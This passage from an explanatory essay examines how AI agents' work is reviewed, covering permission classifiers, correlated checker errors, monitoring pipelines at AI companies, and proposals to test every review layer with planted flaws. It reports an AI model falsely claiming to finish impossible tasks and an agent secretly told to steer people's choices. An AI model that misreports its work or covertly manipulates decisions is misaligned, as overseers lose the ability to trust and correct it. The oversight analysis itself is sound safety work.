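Many developers have already stopped reviewing commands. Anthropic found that 5% of command-line users let any shell command run, and another 43% had written rules that in practice allow almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off. For these users, an automated check replaces very little human review.

An automated check can also evaluate every command without slowing down or tiring. On team and enterprise plans, developers who used Anthropic's classifier submitted about 25% more code changes, though the more productive developers may have adopted it first. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automating routine work could give people more time for oversight, but that a company could instead spend that time building more powerful AI.

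Anthropic sells the coding agent and benefits when it runs for longer without interruption, so its evidence needs the usual scrutiny. It reports that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful without slowing people down. But a check that blocked commands at random could also block something in 10% of sessions. To judge whether the classifier is useful, Gusto would need to know how many of the blocked commands were dangerous.

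The main objection to automated review is that an AI checker may fail on the same outputs as the AI it checks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI systems that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data are likely to make related mistakes. Two automated checks that each stop 89% of errors would together stop 98.8% if their misses were unrelated, but only 89% if they missed exactly the same errors.

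But people's errors aren't independent of the machine's either. Anthropic's testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier had caught and only 5.2% of those it had missed. Bowkis and colleagues describe one way this overlap could grow. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves human checkers with the ones they don't.

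AI reviewers can also trust an AI too much. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI model checked drafts of business briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment used one model, but it suggests that employers should plant errors to test automated checkers as well as people. They can give the same errors to checkers from different developers and count the errors that every checker misses.

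They will also need to repeat the test. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

Another objection to replacing a human check is that somebody has to answer for mistakes, and nobody can sue a classifier or take away its licence. Where the law requires a human decision, the human check has to stay. Elsewhere, the responsible person could be a manager who decides what the automated check blocks, sees its error rates and can switch it off, rather than someone who approves every item. The Cigna doctors put their names to decisions, but they spent only about a second on each claim they rejected, so this gave patients little protection.

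People who stop checking may also lose the skill they need to audit the AI. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who give up hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of code and systems needed to find errors. This is plausible, since unaided performance fell among the Polish endoscopists. But a developer who clicks "approve" all day doesn't maintain much skill either. One day a month of unaided work would take about 5% of their time and probably do more to maintain their skill.

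### Human review inside AI companies

AI companies already rely mainly on automated review of their internal AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report for Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), describes how this works at Anthropic. Each week, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, other software filters and summarises them, and people review about 50.

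The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic's August Risk Report. A rud.is blog post (2026) examining the report gives the same number and adds that the reviewers are researchers who specialise in controlling AI. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every 1,000, Pistillo and colleagues calculate a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so a person reads about one in every one to two million. The calculation covers only the internal platform that Anthropic uses most.

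OpenAI's figures are similar in scale. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000, or around 46 a week, triggered a moderate alert and went to its safety and security teams. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests, and no real session triggered the highest level of alert.

OpenAI also says its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is a useful check, but employees probably report the cases that are easiest to notice, so the monitor could still be missing many harder ones.

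Reading such a small share isn't necessarily bad practice. If the filter discards only harmless transcripts, people lose nothing by skipping them, and without a filter they could waste most of their time. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI auditors raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of their flags were right. Whether people are reading too little depends on how many real problems the filter discards, which can't be determined from the number of transcripts they read.

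These reviewers also have a different job from a developer approving commands, because they mostly see what a monitor has already flagged. They can dismiss false alarms but can't easily catch what the monitor missed. Suppose agents make 100 serious mistakes. If the monitor flags 90, the filter passes on 81 of those, and reviewers recognise 60% of the mistakes they see, they will stop about 49. A monitor that flagged all 100 would raise that only to 54, but reviewers who recognised 90% would raise it to 73.

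Nobody outside the companies knows whether the real figure for reviewers is 60% or 90%. Apollo has tested automated checks at both companies by planting flaws, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the human reviewers. They quote Anthropic as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

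### Measuring every layer at once

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report the share of planted flaws that get past every layer of checks, automated and human. In the example above, that would be 51%. This is a better measure than the number of transcripts people read, because a company can't improve it just by having staff skim more transcripts. Apollo runs such tests, so it could benefit if governments required them, but the proposal closely resembles what airports and exam boards already do.

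A single percentage wouldn't show which layer had failed, so companies should also report each layer's results. A company could test its reviewers in 12 weeks by planting a flaw in five of the 50 transcripts they read each week. That would give about 60 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within ten percentage points. Someone outside the company should choose the flaws, since easy ones would make any system look good. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices and monitor figures like these.

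The second proposed measure is the time from an agent's action to a person's fix. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the case three minutes later. Staff then took another two and a half hours to stop the run, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

They also warn that a sudden rise in flags could overwhelm reviewers, who would take about two years to clear 5,000 flags at 50 a week. That estimate assumes a person must review every flag. Anthropic's monitors already raise 100,000 flags a week, and if the filter works at its usual rate, 5,000 more would add only two or three for people to review. The danger is greater if the new flags are real, because the filter should then pass on far more of them.

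They also propose a measure for decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model. Companies would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and report how many the decision-makers overrule. As a reason for concern, the report cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. That result is much less worrying if they would have chosen that option 80% of the time anyway than if they would have chosen it half the time.

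### When nobody can follow the output

Some AI output is too long or too difficult for any person to check in full. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading everything the agents wrote would take one person at least 3,500 years of full-time work.

A verifier can still certify a good deal about such a result. A computer has checked the proof, so a mathematician doesn't have to follow the agents' reasoning or understand how they found the proof. The mathematician does have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one people wanted proved, and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions.

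Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like this "crisp" because experts can agree on what counts as success. They call tasks without a clear standard "fuzzy", and are most concerned about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding whether a new AI model is safe to release. Researchers can't safely find out by releasing the model and waiting for a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much those reveal.

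Splitting verification work into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to check, but somebody still has to judge how the pieces fit together. Suppose ten tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. A verifier could confirm that every test ran correctly and still approve a far too confident conclusion.

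For fuzzy work, a verifier can certify that an experiment ran as described, that the reported numbers match the records, and that the AI did well on earlier questions whose answers people now know. The evidence has to come from the records, not the AI's own account. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of attempts.

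A verifier's verdict should state what they checked. A doctor might confirm that the doses in an AI's treatment plan match the prescription and that the studies it cites exist, without vouching for a diagnosis based on a pattern that no doctor can see. Verifiers also need the option to say that they can't judge an output. The employer can then ask a specialist, try the output somewhere it can do little harm, or decide not to use it. If verifiers can only approve or reject, many will approve what they don't understand, and those approvals will appear in the records as checks.
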